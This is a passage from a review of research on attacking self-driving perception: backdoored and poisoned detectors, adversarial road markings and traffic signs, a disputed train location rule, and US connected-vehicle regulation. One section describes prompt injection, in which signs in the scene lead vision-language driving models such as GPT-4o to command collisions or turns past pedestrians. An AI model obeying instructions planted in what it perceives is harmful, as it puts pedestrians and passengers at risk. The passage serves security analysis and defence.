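Pedestrians were also harder to erase than cars. In the simpler attack, which has no extra condition, the network relabelled 75% of person pixels as road, compared with 94% of car pixels. It relabelled only 1% of train pixels, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the small number of trains in the data. Rare targets seem harder to attack, as they were in the poisoning experiments by Gupta and colleagues. Rarity may also limit conditional attacks, since the attacker needs enough training examples that meet the condition. Zhang and colleagues chose their car colour partly because the dataset contained many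 cars of that colour.

### Triggers that people already wear or carry

An attacker who uses an artificial trigger, like the printed patches that hide a pedestrian from an unmodified detector, has to get it to the victim. A backdoor can avoid this if its trigger is something people already have with them.

The T-shirt experiment in *Dangerous Cloaking* was an early example. Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) say in *CIS-BA* that the experiment used many real photographs to train the detector on the shirt, and that the attack had a range of about 10 metres. They argue that clothing is an unreliable trigger because its colours and patterns change with light and viewing angle.

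Zhao and colleagues use an arrangement of objects as the trigger: a person holding a certain everyday item in a certain position relative to their body. Training labels record where each object is, so the attacker can search them for people in that arrangement and delete those people's boxes without changing the photographs. The researchers altered the labels of 1,779 of COCO's 118,287 training images, or 1.5%, and had no control over training.

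The tests covered two detectors and nine videos of real people, about 17,000 frames in all. In six videos, the arrangement stayed the same while the light, distance or viewing angle varied. On average across these videos, the attacks made the detectors miss or mislabel the person in 98.8% to 99.7% of frames, depending on the detector and the goal. In the other three, the arrangement varied within the permitted range, and the averages were 95.4% to 98.0%.

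Zhao and colleagues also measured how often their backdoor activated when it should not have, which the study of the conditional attack on cars did not report. Their last three videos include frames in which the same person held the same item in a position outside the range. The backdoor wrongly activated in 0.5% to 3.9% of those frames on average, and in 11% in the worst case. So the detectors had learned something close to the intended rule, and the item alone was usually not enough to activate the backdoor. In one image with three people, only the person in the right arrangement was affected.

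Most of the errors occurred when the arrangement was near the edge of the range. This matters for a moving car because such errors tend to occur in consecutive frames. In the video where the disappearing attack did worst, one detector still found the person in 8% of the frames, about four seconds out of fifty. A tracker of the kind Jia and colleagues studied needs only about a fifth of a second of steady detection to start a track, so it would have had time to register the person if even part of those four seconds was continuous.

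The videos also cover a narrow range of conditions. The three in which the arrangement changes show two people and two copies of the item, indoors and at one distance. A phone in a fixed position recorded all the videos, and nobody was more than 17 metres away. That is less than half the stopping distance of a car at 45 mph, so the tests do not show whether the person would have been hidden when the car had to start braking.

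A backdoor triggered by an ordinary item that people wear or carry can act like a subpopulation attack. Anyone with the item can activate the failure without knowing it, even if the attacker is far away. What people wear or carry often depends on their work, age, health or religion, so the backdoor could affect one group far more than others even if its trigger isn't defined by group membership.

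The match would rarely be exact, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group makes up 2% of pedestrians, and that 60% of its members and 1% of other people carry a certain item. If the backdoor hides 95% of carriers, the target damage for the group is 57 percentage points and the collateral damage is just under 1 point. Despite that large difference in rates, among 10,000 pedestrians the detector would miss 114 members of the group and 93 other people, because the others are so much more numerous.

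Natural triggers have another weakness for the attacker because they also appear in clean test data. If the arrangement is as common in COCO's 5,000 validation images as in the training images, about 75 of them contain it. The problem still barely shows in the usual score, which averages precision over 80 object classes. A 2-point drop in precision for people would lower that score by only 0.025 points. In the experiment, the disappearing attack lowered one detector's score from 68.9 to 68.6 and left the other's almost unchanged. Someone who sorted the test images by what people were carrying might have found the failure in an afternoon.

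### Why digital triggers often fail outdoors

Most triggers in published experiments are patterns that software pastes into an image. On a road, the same pattern would look larger as the car approached, appear in different parts of the image and change shape with the viewing angle. A model that has learned one version may not respond to the others.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, measured how much an attack weakens when its trigger changes size or position. They trained a transformer-based detector to relabel every object in an image when a trigger pattern appeared in one corner. The attack succeeded 87% of the time with the trigger at its trained size, but less than 10% of the time when they shrank it to a fifth of its width. For comparison, they tested a BadNets-style attack that made objects disappear. It succeeded 97% of the time with the trigger in its usual place, but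 only 16% on average across the whole image.

Liu and colleagues addressed this by photographing an everyday object from several angles and inserting it into the training images at many sizes and positions, so the detector had to learn the object itself rather than one fixed pattern. They report that this made attacks 36.62% more effective than earlier methods under standard conditions, and 70.81% more effective when the trigger could be anywhere in the image. Because they inserted the object digitally into COCO images, the experiments simulate changes in size, position and angle but not the lighting or partial obstruction found on a street.

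Attacks can become much less effective when tested on real objects. The disappearing attack by Dunnett and colleagues hid 93% to 98% of signs with digital triggers, but 60% to 85% in photographs of physical signs. Earlier attacks did worse. One, which deletes the boxes around triggered signs in the training data, succeeded on 0.5% to 70% of the physical signs, depending on the detector.

LiDAR adds a difficulty absent from camera images because the sensor records how strongly a surface reflects its laser, which depends on the material and the angle, and receives fewer points from distant objects. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) argue in *MOBA* that earlier digital triggers ignored these effects. When they re-created two earlier attacks with a real object on a vehicle, the attacks succeeded only 34% to 50% of the time on three LiDAR detectors.

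Chaturvedi and colleagues chose a material for its reflection and simulated that reflection in the poisoned training data. In most tests, they tried to make the detector draw a much smaller box around the vehicle. The attack succeeded 90% to 94% of the time on the three LiDAR detectors and 96% on a detector that combines LiDAR with a camera. With objects of other materials that looked much the same to a person, it succeeded only 37% to 78% of the time.

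Making the vehicle vanish worked 95% of the time on one of the LiDAR detectors but 58% of the time on the detector that also used a camera. The poisoned examples had altered LiDAR data and normal camera images, so the camera probably supplied evidence that the vehicle was still there. It gave no comparable protection against the smaller boxes, which could make a car misjudge how much room it had.

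These percentages probably come from small samples. The team recorded about 500 pairs of camera and LiDAR data, but the main success rates for the combined detector all match whole numbers out of 49 (47 out of 49 is 95.9%). If the sample size was 49, the true rate behind that 95.9% could be from about 86% to 99%. The target was always a vehicle, so the results don't directly show whether the attack works on pedestrians, who return far fewer LiDAR points.

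### How much access the attacker needs

The five studies make very different assumptions about what the attacker controls.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Share of training data poisoned | Real-world material in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Some images and their labels | 5% to 50% | None |
| Dunnett and colleagues | The training process | 50% | Photographs of signs with physical triggers |
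| Liu and colleagues | The whole model and its training | 30% or 70% | Photographs of a real object, inserted digitally |
| Zhao and colleagues | Labels only | 1.5% | Nine videos |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | Some LiDAR data and their labels | 5% to 15% | About 500 camera and LiDAR recordings |

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone cannot reliably plant a backdoor in a detector. When they poisoned more of the data, earlier attacks meant to make objects disappear either improved little or made the detector worse on clean images. The TNO team had similar trouble with its images of military vehicles. Yet Zhao and colleagues planted a backdoor by changing 1.5% of the labels.

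The results are compatible if the kind of trigger matters. Dunnett and colleagues tested small patterns stamped onto objects, which may barely register after a detector has shrunk the image internally. An item that a person holds is larger and has a shape that pretrained detectors already recognise. Zhao and colleagues also relabelled every example of the arrangement that their search found, which left few or no correctly labelled examples to counteract the false ones. But they tried only two detectors from one family, so their attack may work as unevenly across designs as the older ones.

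Poisoning even 1.5% of the training images may be hard. An annotator who handles 5% of the images would see only about 89 of the 1,779 that contain the arrangement. Zhao and colleagues found that the attack became unreliable when fewer than about 0.9% of all training images were poisoned, or 60% of those containing the arrangement. Their test reduced the number of examples of the arrangement. A lone annotator would face a worse problem, because honest annotators would label the remaining examples correctly. The attack therefore suits someone who controls most of the labelling, such as a contractor.

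Chaturvedi and colleagues consider an attacker who alters a public dataset. Their attack on the combined detector succeeded 96% of the time when 15% of the data was poisoned, and 65% of the time when 5% was.

Attackers who control training do not face these limits, but they have to get their model into the car. Dunnett and colleagues point to outsourced training and outside pretrained models as possible routes, and Liu and colleagues assume a provider who publishes a poisoned model for others to download. A developer would normally train such a model further on its own data, which may weaken the backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues tried this with 50 to 100 clean images, and in most cases the disappearing attack still worked more than 40% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues retrained their network on 10% of the clean data, the conditional attack's success rate fell from 92% to 54%. A car maker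 would probably use far more data than either team, which might weaken the backdoor further.

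## Can perception be made to fail in a chosen place?

A backdoor triggered by something a person carries can work wherever that person goes. To confine the failure to one place, such as a junction or a country, an attacker can put something there that misleads every susceptible car that passes, or make the car's software behave differently there.

The concepts of target and collateral damage still apply, but the filter now selects inputs by where the car recorded them. A roadside object may fool only a small share of the passing cars. To use invented numbers, if 20,000 vehicles use a road each day and 1% of them run software that the object can fool, about 200 cars a day are at risk, whoever is inside them. If the failure is in the software instead, the attacker doesn't have to visit the place.

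### Altered road surfaces

Some of the best-known attacks at a fixed spot targeted lane detection, the part of perception that finds the markings a car steers by. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), from the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, described attacks on Tesla's driver-assistance system. The researchers first found that Autopilot's lane recognition had "good robustness", according to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*. It coped well with broken or partly hidden lines. But a few small additions to the road surface made Autopilot follow a false lane towards oncoming traffic.

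Both results may have the same cause. To follow worn lines, a system has to detect lanes from weak evidence, which also leads it to detect more false ones. Security researchers use the term "appearing attack" for making a system report something that is not there.

According to its abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, the Tencent team had full administrator access to the Autopilot computer, which a stranger at the roadside would not have. Tesla called the lane attack unrealistic, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic*. That reply is more convincing for a driver-assistance system, where a person should be watching the road, than for a driverless car.

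A follow-up study from 2021, *Too Good to Be Safe*, tested the idea more systematically on a Tesla Model S. The researchers calculated which changes to the camera image would create a lane, then designed road markings to produce them. They report that very unobtrusive changes were enough to mislead the car while it was steering itself.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) uses a road patch that looks to a human driver like an ordinary, dirty repair. The patch's pattern shifts the lane that the model detects, and the steering follows. A lane-centring system fits a curve to the detected lane, so the researchers had to include that step when they calculated the pattern.

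*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) compares the two approaches. The road patch has a high success rate, but the attacker needs full knowledge of the target model and considerable effort to install the patch. The researchers have had less success with false lane lines, but they consider a car's weakness to false lines more serious because that attack is much easier to carry out.

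The same comparison mentions another team that misled a Model S at night with projected lane lines. The projection leaves no trace, so an investigator who returned the next day would find a normal road and couldn't rule out an attack just because the failure didn't recur.

These results don't show how current cars would react, because the software has changed a great deal since then. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) points out that physical attacks of this kind typically make the output of perception abnormal before the error reaches the steering. This probably still applies to systems built as a chain of modules, so a check between perception and steering could look for the abnormal output.

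### Signs that give orders

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, to decide what the car should do. Such a model can read, so an attacker can try to give it written instructions. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed written commands in the scene and measured how often the model followed them. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it was only meant to look at.

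The method assumes that the attacker never touches the car but can query the same model and knows the standing instructions the developer gave it. An automated search then looks for text that works across many images, because the attacker may know the place well but cannot know exactly what picture the car will take there.

Burbano and colleagues tested the attack on DriveLM, a research system that asks a model a series of questions about six camera images, ending with what the car should do, such as brake or turn. The researchers digitally added signs to photographs from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. When DriveLM used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, it gave the attacker's chosen answer 81.8% of the time. The rate was almost the same for photographs not used to design the signs, so the attack does not depend on one place.

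The team also printed signs to test on a small robot car. Another robot blocked its path, so the correct decision was to stop. The table gives the share of decisions that matched what the attacker wanted, with and without a sign. InternVL2.5 is a smaller model that anyone can download.

| Test | Model | No sign | With sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new photographs | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM, new photographs | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |
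| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to the side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, sign to the side | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 42.1% |

In the DriveLM test, InternVL2.5 gave the attacker's answer for a third of the photographs even without a sign, so the sign added only about 18 points. The rates with and without the sign each have a reported spread of 15 or 16 points either way. GPT-4o was far easier to mislead with a sign, although it made better decisions than InternVL2.5 when there was none. Burbano and colleagues attribute its greater vulnerability to its better reading. If they are right, more capable models could be more vulnerable to this attack, unless their developers train them to distrust text in the scene.

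The percentages in the robot results seem to count commands rather than collisions. Burbano and colleagues define success as a command that drives the car into the obstacle, but they describe an evaluation on photographs from the car's camera. For the comparison without an attack, they also removed the objects that had carried the signs, so the test does not show how the model would react to a harmless sign in the same position.

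GPT-4o's explanations leave little doubt that it was reading the text on the sign. In one robot test, its output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, then gave the sign as a reason to move forward. In one DriveLM scene, it braked for people on a crossing when there was no sign, but chose to turn when the sign was in view, although people were still crossing.

An altered traffic sign makes a model misread what is in front of it. Here the model read the sign correctly and could still identify pedestrians and other vehicles, but it made a dangerous decision. Measuring how often the model misses pedestrians would not reveal this failure. A second sensor that also detected the pedestrians would help only if another part of the car could overrule the model.

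Burbano and colleagues ran one test in which the vehicle kept moving and making decisions, but the vehicle was a simulated drone choosing a roof to land on. The drone always chose the safer roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign on it.

Burbano and colleagues did not test a production vehicle, and newer models have since replaced both GPT-4o and InternVL2.5. They used the two models without extra training for driving. They doubt that such training would remove the weakness unless it included attacks, but they did not test this.

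A car that ignored all writing except on official traffic signs would miss the signs that road workers sometimes hold up, which it needs to obey. Burbano and colleagues point out that requiring proof of who wrote an instruction works in a closed setting such as a home, but not on a public street. They conclude that the model must judge whether an instruction makes sense given what else it can see. GPT-4o failed to do this when it noticed the obstacle but followed the sign anyway.

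### How could software recognise a place?

A malicious rule could be in the ordinary code around the object detector rather than in the detector itself. That code can use the car's map position, so the rule could delete pedestrians from the object list whenever the car is inside a certain area. Testing the detector alone would find nothing wrong, because the detector would be sound.

Alternatively, an attacker could try to train the detector to recognise the place by sight. A single junction looks different in rain, at night and from each approach, so the training data would need many poisoned images of it. A country's road signs, lane markings and number plates appear in a large share of the street images taken there, and a model could in principle learn to respond to them.

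The backdoor experiments described so far made the failure depend on added patterns, on objects or on how a person held something. None made it depend on location. The closest design to adapt would be the conditional attack by Zhang and colleagues, with location replacing the car's colour as the condition. But they did not show that the failure depended on the colour, so there is little reason to assume that a network would learn to fail only in the chosen place.

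The failure is also easier to notice when the chosen place is larger. As an invented example, suppose a detector normally misses 5% of pedestrians, but a hidden rule makes it miss 90% in the chosen place. If that place is a junction with one in 10,000 of the pedestrians in the test data, the overall miss rate rises by less than 0.01 percentage points. If it is a country with 5% of them, the rate rises from 5% to 9.25%, which a developer would almost certainly notice.

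A country-wide failure would therefore go unnoticed mainly if the developer had little test data from that country. Even someone who noticed it could mistake it for the ordinary loss of accuracy in an unfamiliar country.

### Traffic conditions as a trigger

Traffic conditions can trigger a backdoor, as can things a camera sees. *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies a backdoor in the controller, the software that decides how hard to accelerate or brake, rather than in perception. The trigger is a combination of the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them. In the scenario, the attacker drives the vehicle ahead and wants the automated car to run into it, to claim insurance money.

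Li and colleagues asked from which traffic conditions the attacker could bring the car to its trigger. Let $x$ be the current state, meaning the two speeds and the gap, and let $G$ be the set of states that activate the backdoor. Let $u$ be the way the attacker drives. The backwards reachable set for a time $t$ is then

$$R(t)=\{x : \text{some choice of } u \text{ brings the traffic from } x \text{ into } G \text{ in time } t\}$$

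For example, the attacker can reach the trigger in five seconds by driving if and only if the traffic is already in $R(5\text{ s})$.

Computing the set normally requires equations for how the vehicles move, but the automated car's controller was a trained model with no simple equation. Li and colleagues recorded simulated driving and fitted an approximate model to it. They replaced the three original quantities with ten combinations whose changes could be described by linear equations. They then worked backwards from the trigger states to compute the set.

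To check the result, the team picked 1,000 starting states at random from the computed sets, for times of up to ten seconds. The attacker's driving brought over 99% of them to the trigger, which is good evidence that the calculation was accurate in the simulator. The 99% applies only to states that the calculation had already marked as dangerous, not to traffic conditions in general. Li and colleagues do not estimate how often ordinary traffic enters those states.

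In the illustrated run, the automated car was travelling at about 4 m/s, some 2.2 metres behind a vehicle moving at about 2 m/s. If both held their speed, they would collide in 1.1 seconds. The trigger is thus a state in which any sound controller would already be braking hard. After a real crash, it might be hard to tell a controller with such a backdoor from one that simply handled emergencies badly.

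Li and colleagues call the reachable sets "security-critical areas", but these are areas on a graph of speeds and distances, not places on a map. Their simulated road was a single-lane ring 230 metres long, where one place is much like another. On real roads, drivers brake sharply and leave short gaps more often at some junctions than at others, so a backdoor triggered by traffic conditions might activate mostly at those junctions, even if it contained no information about location. The study did not test this. The same calculation could also help a defender, and Li and colleagues suggest designing controllers that keep traffic out of the dangerous sets.

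### Trains that stopped at the workshop

The closest reported case of a vehicle with a rule about location involves Polish trains. Newag, a Polish manufacturer, makes regional trains called Impuls. SPS, an independent repair company, was servicing some of them and could not get them to start. It hired Dragon Sector, a group of ethical hackers, to find out why.

The trains' control software kept them from running if GPS showed they had spent a certain number of days at an independent workshop, according to 404 Media's *Polish hackers repaired trains the manufacturer artificially bricked*. The rail news site RAILTARGET reports that the hackers found the coordinates of workshops in the software after several months of work. Newag, the manufacturer, said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but some 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention such a system.

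Newag has consistently denied that it programmed its trains to fail in other companies' workshops, and has sued its critics. Krechetov and Savenkova's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* describes a suit in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement, and a planned counterclaim by SPS. By March 2026, there were two suits, with Newag demanding more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, according to *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web. The defendants include individual members of Dragon Sector. The article reports no judgment in either case. Poland's competition office has also opened an inquiry into Newag's market practices.

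Newag accuses the hackers and SPS of interfering unlawfully with the trains' software. Dragon Sector replied in a statement published by Railway Technology that all the trains still run the original, unmodified code. No court has ruled on the dispute, so the location rule remains a detailed allegation by the people who examined the software, and the manufacturer rejects it.

If the allegation is true, the rule was in ordinary code, where analysts could eventually find a list of coordinates. The same approach would work on a car if someone had put a location rule in the code around the detector, but not if the detector itself had been trained to recognise a place by sight. Such a model stores what it has learned in millions of numbers and contains no list of coordinates to find.

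Volkswagen's emissions software is a better-established case of a hidden condition. In 2015, the company admitted that software in its diesel cars could detect an official emissions test and reduce pollution to the legal level only while the test was running, while on the road the cars emitted far more. The test triggered the change, not a location, but a location rule could have the same effect if it made a car behave well on the test track and worse elsewhere.

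Neither case involved perception. The trains reportedly used position and time, and the Volkswagen software detected the test from the car's own operating signals. In both cases, suspicion fell on the manufacturer, which had legitimate access to the software and a commercial reason to misuse it. Researchers studying poisoned perception models more often assume that the attacker is an outsider or a dishonest supplier.

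### A whole country as the target

According to Dragon Sector, the Impuls trains cannot receive software updates remotely, so any location rule had to be installed in advance. Many modern cars can receive remote updates, so whoever controls the updates could send a harmful version only to cars in one country and withdraw it later, without hiding a location rule in the software.

The US government treats manipulation by the makers of connected cars as a security risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) sets out a rule that took effect on 17 March 2025. The rule restricts the import and sale of connected vehicles, and of certain hardware and software for them, if China or Russia owns the supplier, controls it or has legal authority over it.

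The Bureau, part of the US Department of Commerce, argues that both governments can legally compel companies to cooperate with their security services. This could allow them to collect sensitive data from vehicles in the United States, or to access the vehicles remotely and manipulate them. The Bureau also cites malware that China has already placed on US computer and infrastructure networks. These arguments concern capability and motive, and the rule's introduction cites no case in which a foreign government had manipulated a car. It also does not discuss attacks on perception.

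The rule still covers perception software. The Bureau first considered six vehicle systems, including driver assistance and battery management, but many commenters asked it to narrow the list. It settled on the systems that connect a car to the outside world and the software for automated driving, which would normally include the models that detect pedestrians. The rule also bars manufacturers tied to China or Russia from offering commercial services with automated vehicles in the United States, according to *US BIS final rule prohibits imports, sales of connected vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. This appears to rule out robotaxi services.

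The rule prohibits software based on who made it, not what it does. Companies declare that they have not dealt in prohibited products, which doesn't require testing whether a detector fails for certain people or places. The rule can therefore exclude a backdoored model without anyone having to find the backdoor. But it also excludes harmless software, and does nothing about a dishonest employee at a supplier with no ties to either country.

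The software ban applies from the 2027 model year. Power Progress' *Off-highway machines could fall foul of Connected Vehicle Rule* (2026) reports that Polestar, an electric car brand owned by the Chinese company Geely, will stop selling its cars in the United States from that model year. Geely also owns Volvo, which has not faced a similar ban. The ban affects American brands too. Ford has asked for permission to keep importing its Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). Bea's *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (2026) explains that Ford needs permission because the car has software installed in China.

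Congress may go further. Legislation proposed by July 2026 would add limits on ownership and could affect carmakers based outside China (Yu, 2026, *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*). By early December, lawmakers from both parties had agreed on a bill to ban vehicles and connected technology linked to China and other foreign adversaries, with the first bans due in January 2027 (Vimal, 2026, *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*).

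## Do the attacks work on commercial cars and sensors?

Most experiments described so far used research models or simulators. Tests on commercial cars have mainly involved traffic signs. Researchers have tried both appearing attacks, which create a false sign, and hiding attacks, which make the car miss a real one.

### Early experiments with signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it a speed-limit sign. The classifier did so in all 15 photographs, taken from different distances and angles, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a video shot from a moving car. It labelled an unaltered sign correctly every time. The margin was sometimes small, as in one photograph where the classifier gave the speed-limit label 37% confidence and the correct label 31%.

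The team tested the stickers on a classifier it had built itself, not on a car's own software, and used full knowledge of that classifier to design them. In the driving tests, it recorded images with a smartphone from a car moving at no more than 20 mph, then cropped each image by hand to show the sign. When it cropped less precisely, the attack's average success rate was 70%.

A car's detector has to find a sign before reading it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two standard detectors on the same photographs and videos. Both found the altered stop signs about as well as unaltered ones. Lu and colleagues argued that a detector never places its box around a sign exactly the same way twice, so a pattern would have to fool it despite many small shifts. They saw no evidence that such a pattern existed.

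Later in 2017, Eykholt's team reported an improved version of its attack that did fool a detector, and three of the four members of Lu's team published a successful attack of their own.

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a test on two 2016 Teslas. The security company's researchers slightly altered a 35 mph sign, and the cars' Mobileye cameras read it as 85 mph. The cruise control could take its speed from the sign, so the car began to accelerate. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reports that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but McAfee says the driver braked well before the car reached 85 mph.

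The researchers had first developed the attack on their own classifier, which took several carefully placed stickers to fool. The Tesla's camera took less to fool, so a commercial product can be more easily fooled than a research model. But the weakness seems to have been specific to that generation of camera. The team could not fool a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newer camera, although they tested it only briefly.

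### Four cars on a rooftop

Eykholt and colleagues measured whether an attack fooled one model on single images (model-level success), while McAfee measured whether it changed what the whole car reported or did (system-level success). In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found six earlier studies that used printed patterns to hide signs or make false ones appear. Only two of the six tested a commercial car, and each tested a single car model.

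Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 bestselling in the United States. One could detect only stop signs, two could detect only speed-limit signs, and one could detect both, which gave the team five functions to attack. They tried to hide signs with patterns made using three published methods. Since they did not know which detection models the cars used, they designed the patterns on two research detectors. They drove past the altered sign three times for each of the 30 combinations of function, method and detector.

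An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. A stop sign needs to appear before the car reaches it. These cars show a new speed limit only once it applies, so the limit needs to appear just after the car passes the sign.

The attacks succeeded in two of the 30 combinations, a success rate of 6.67%. The car never displayed the sign in those two and displayed it every time in the other 28. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the car that could read both stop signs and speed-limit signs. No attack worked on that car's speed-limit function. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for the same three methods against models they were not designed for.

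The published success rates were also a poor guide to which attacks would work. One of the two successes came from the method with the lowest published rate, 18.9%. The method with the highest, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although its inventors had reported success on a commercial car. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the methods because nobody had released the code, but errors in rebuilding them are unlikely to explain the results, since their versions did about as well as those in the original papers or better.

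Three runs are too few to establish the success rate for any one combination, since an attack that works 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. But only 6 of the 90 runs succeeded, which is fairly strong evidence that these attacks rarely carry over to a new car. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is probably too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, and the team tested only one model from each of four.

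Someone who alters a sign at a junction can choose the place, but these results suggest that they have little control over which cars will miss the sign.

### How a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues think one reason for the failures is a design they call spatial memorization. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it passes that spot, no matter how long that takes.

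The researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign, waited 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still treated the sign as present in every run, even after a minute. The fourth never did, even after the shortest wait. An ordinary tracker keeps a lost object for at most about three seconds.

This memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to make a false one appear. If someone alters a stop sign to hide it, and the attack fails for even one second as a car approaches, the car can detect the sign and store it. The car will then keep displaying the sign even if the attack works perfectly from then on, so the attack has to succeed throughout the approach. An appearing attack needs to succeed for only a moment, because the car stores the false sign and later failures do not remove it.

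Wang and colleagues express this in two formulas. Divide the approach into $m$ parts, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and let $p_j$ be the probability that the attack works in part $j$. Then

$$\text{hiding} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_j, \qquad \text{appearing} = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-p_j)$$

If the car can first detect the sign at distance $d$, travels at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to store a sign, then $m = d/(vt)$.

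For example, with invented numbers, suppose a car can detect a sign from 60 metres away, travels at 12 m/s (about 27 mph) and stores a sign after one second. The approach then takes five seconds, which gives five one-second parts. Assume also that the attack is equally likely to work in each part, that success in one part does not affect the next, and that the car never drops a stored sign early.

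| Chance that the attack works in each part | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 80% | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 77% | over 99.9% |

When each attack works on 50% of single images, their success rates over the whole approach differ by 93.8 percentage points. Wang and colleagues report this gap as possible, and they say "at least" because dividing the approach into more parts would widen it. Judging by single images would put both attacks at 50%, an error of 46.9 points for each. With five parts, the error peaks at 53.5 points, for a hiding attack that works on 67% of images.

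These figures are calculations, not measurements on cars, and they depend heavily on the assumption that the parts are independent. If an attack worked for either all of an approach or none of it, perhaps because of the light that day, both kinds would succeed 50% of the time. Real attacks probably fall somewhere between full independence and this all-or-nothing case.

### What the formulas do to published results

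Wang and colleagues printed several published attacks, photographed them outdoors and measured how often they worked at each distance. They then applied the formulas, averaging over ordinary driving speeds and storage times of up to a second. They used the detectors the attacks had been designed for, which should favour the attacker.

| Hiding attack | Average over single images | Estimated system-level success |
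|---|---|---|
| First method | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Second method | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Third method | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The first method worked on every image taken from 25 to 30 metres away, but on only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres, where a car would almost certainly detect the sign. An average over all distances hides this difference.

The formulas can change which attack appears more effective. On single images, the second hiding method worked about three times as often as an appearing attack from the same paper. But by the system-level estimate, the appearing attack succeeds 87.6% of the time, nearly twice as often as the hiding attack.

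Attacks that make one sign read as another, like those by Eykholt and McAfee's researchers, are harder to analyse. Wang and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one in the car's memory. If the car keeps the earlier reading, the attack must work when the car first detects the sign, but if later readings replace it, the attack must work on the last reading before the car passes a speed-limit sign.

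Memory probably doesn't explain all the failed attacks on the rooftop. The car without memory resisted every attack, and the only two attacks that worked were against a car with it. Wang and colleagues could not examine the cars' software to find out why the others failed. Map data are also an unlikely explanation, because no map would have included temporary signs on top of a car park.

The test speed may also have made hiding attacks look harder than they would be in traffic. The cars started about 50 metres from the sign and drove at 5 mph, the limit on the rooftop. They took about 22 seconds to reach the sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so they had many more chances to detect it.

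### Making a false sign appear

Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the four cars. If their account of memory is right, appearing attacks should work much better. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two commercial cars. The two teams share two members.

Ma and colleagues used an image generator to make patterns that a detector mistakes for a particular traffic sign but most people do not. They designed the patterns on a research detector, without access to either car's software. They then drove each car past a pattern ten times in each arrangement, and the false sign appeared on the dashboard in 97% of passes. This fits the prediction well, but the two studies used different patterns, so memory may not be the only reason their results differ.

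The researchers ran these tests on a sunny afternoon and recorded only what the cars displayed, not whether the cars changed speed. In separate outdoor tests with a camera and research detectors, the patterns worked on 83.3% of video frames on average, but the stop-sign pattern worked on only 47.8% at night. Ma and colleagues expect that memory would raise even the night-time figure to 100% on a real car, but the formula gives 96% with five independent parts. They did not report a test on a car at night.

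In a survey of 121 people who were shown images, only 21% thought the pattern was a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. Many still noticed something odd, and only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life. Drivers would have less time to look, so they might notice less.

Ma and colleagues used a simulator to test whether a false stop sign would affect driving. Their pattern made the car stop in all ten runs, while three patterns made with earlier methods never did, because the car recognised them only at short range, too late to affect its decision. Recognising a pattern for a moment may therefore be enough to put a false sign on the dashboard, but the car must recognise it early enough to stop.

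Wang and colleagues note that a defence against hiding attacks needs to reveal the sign only once during the approach, while a defence against appearing attacks must keep working until the car has passed.

### Obstacles at the wrong distance

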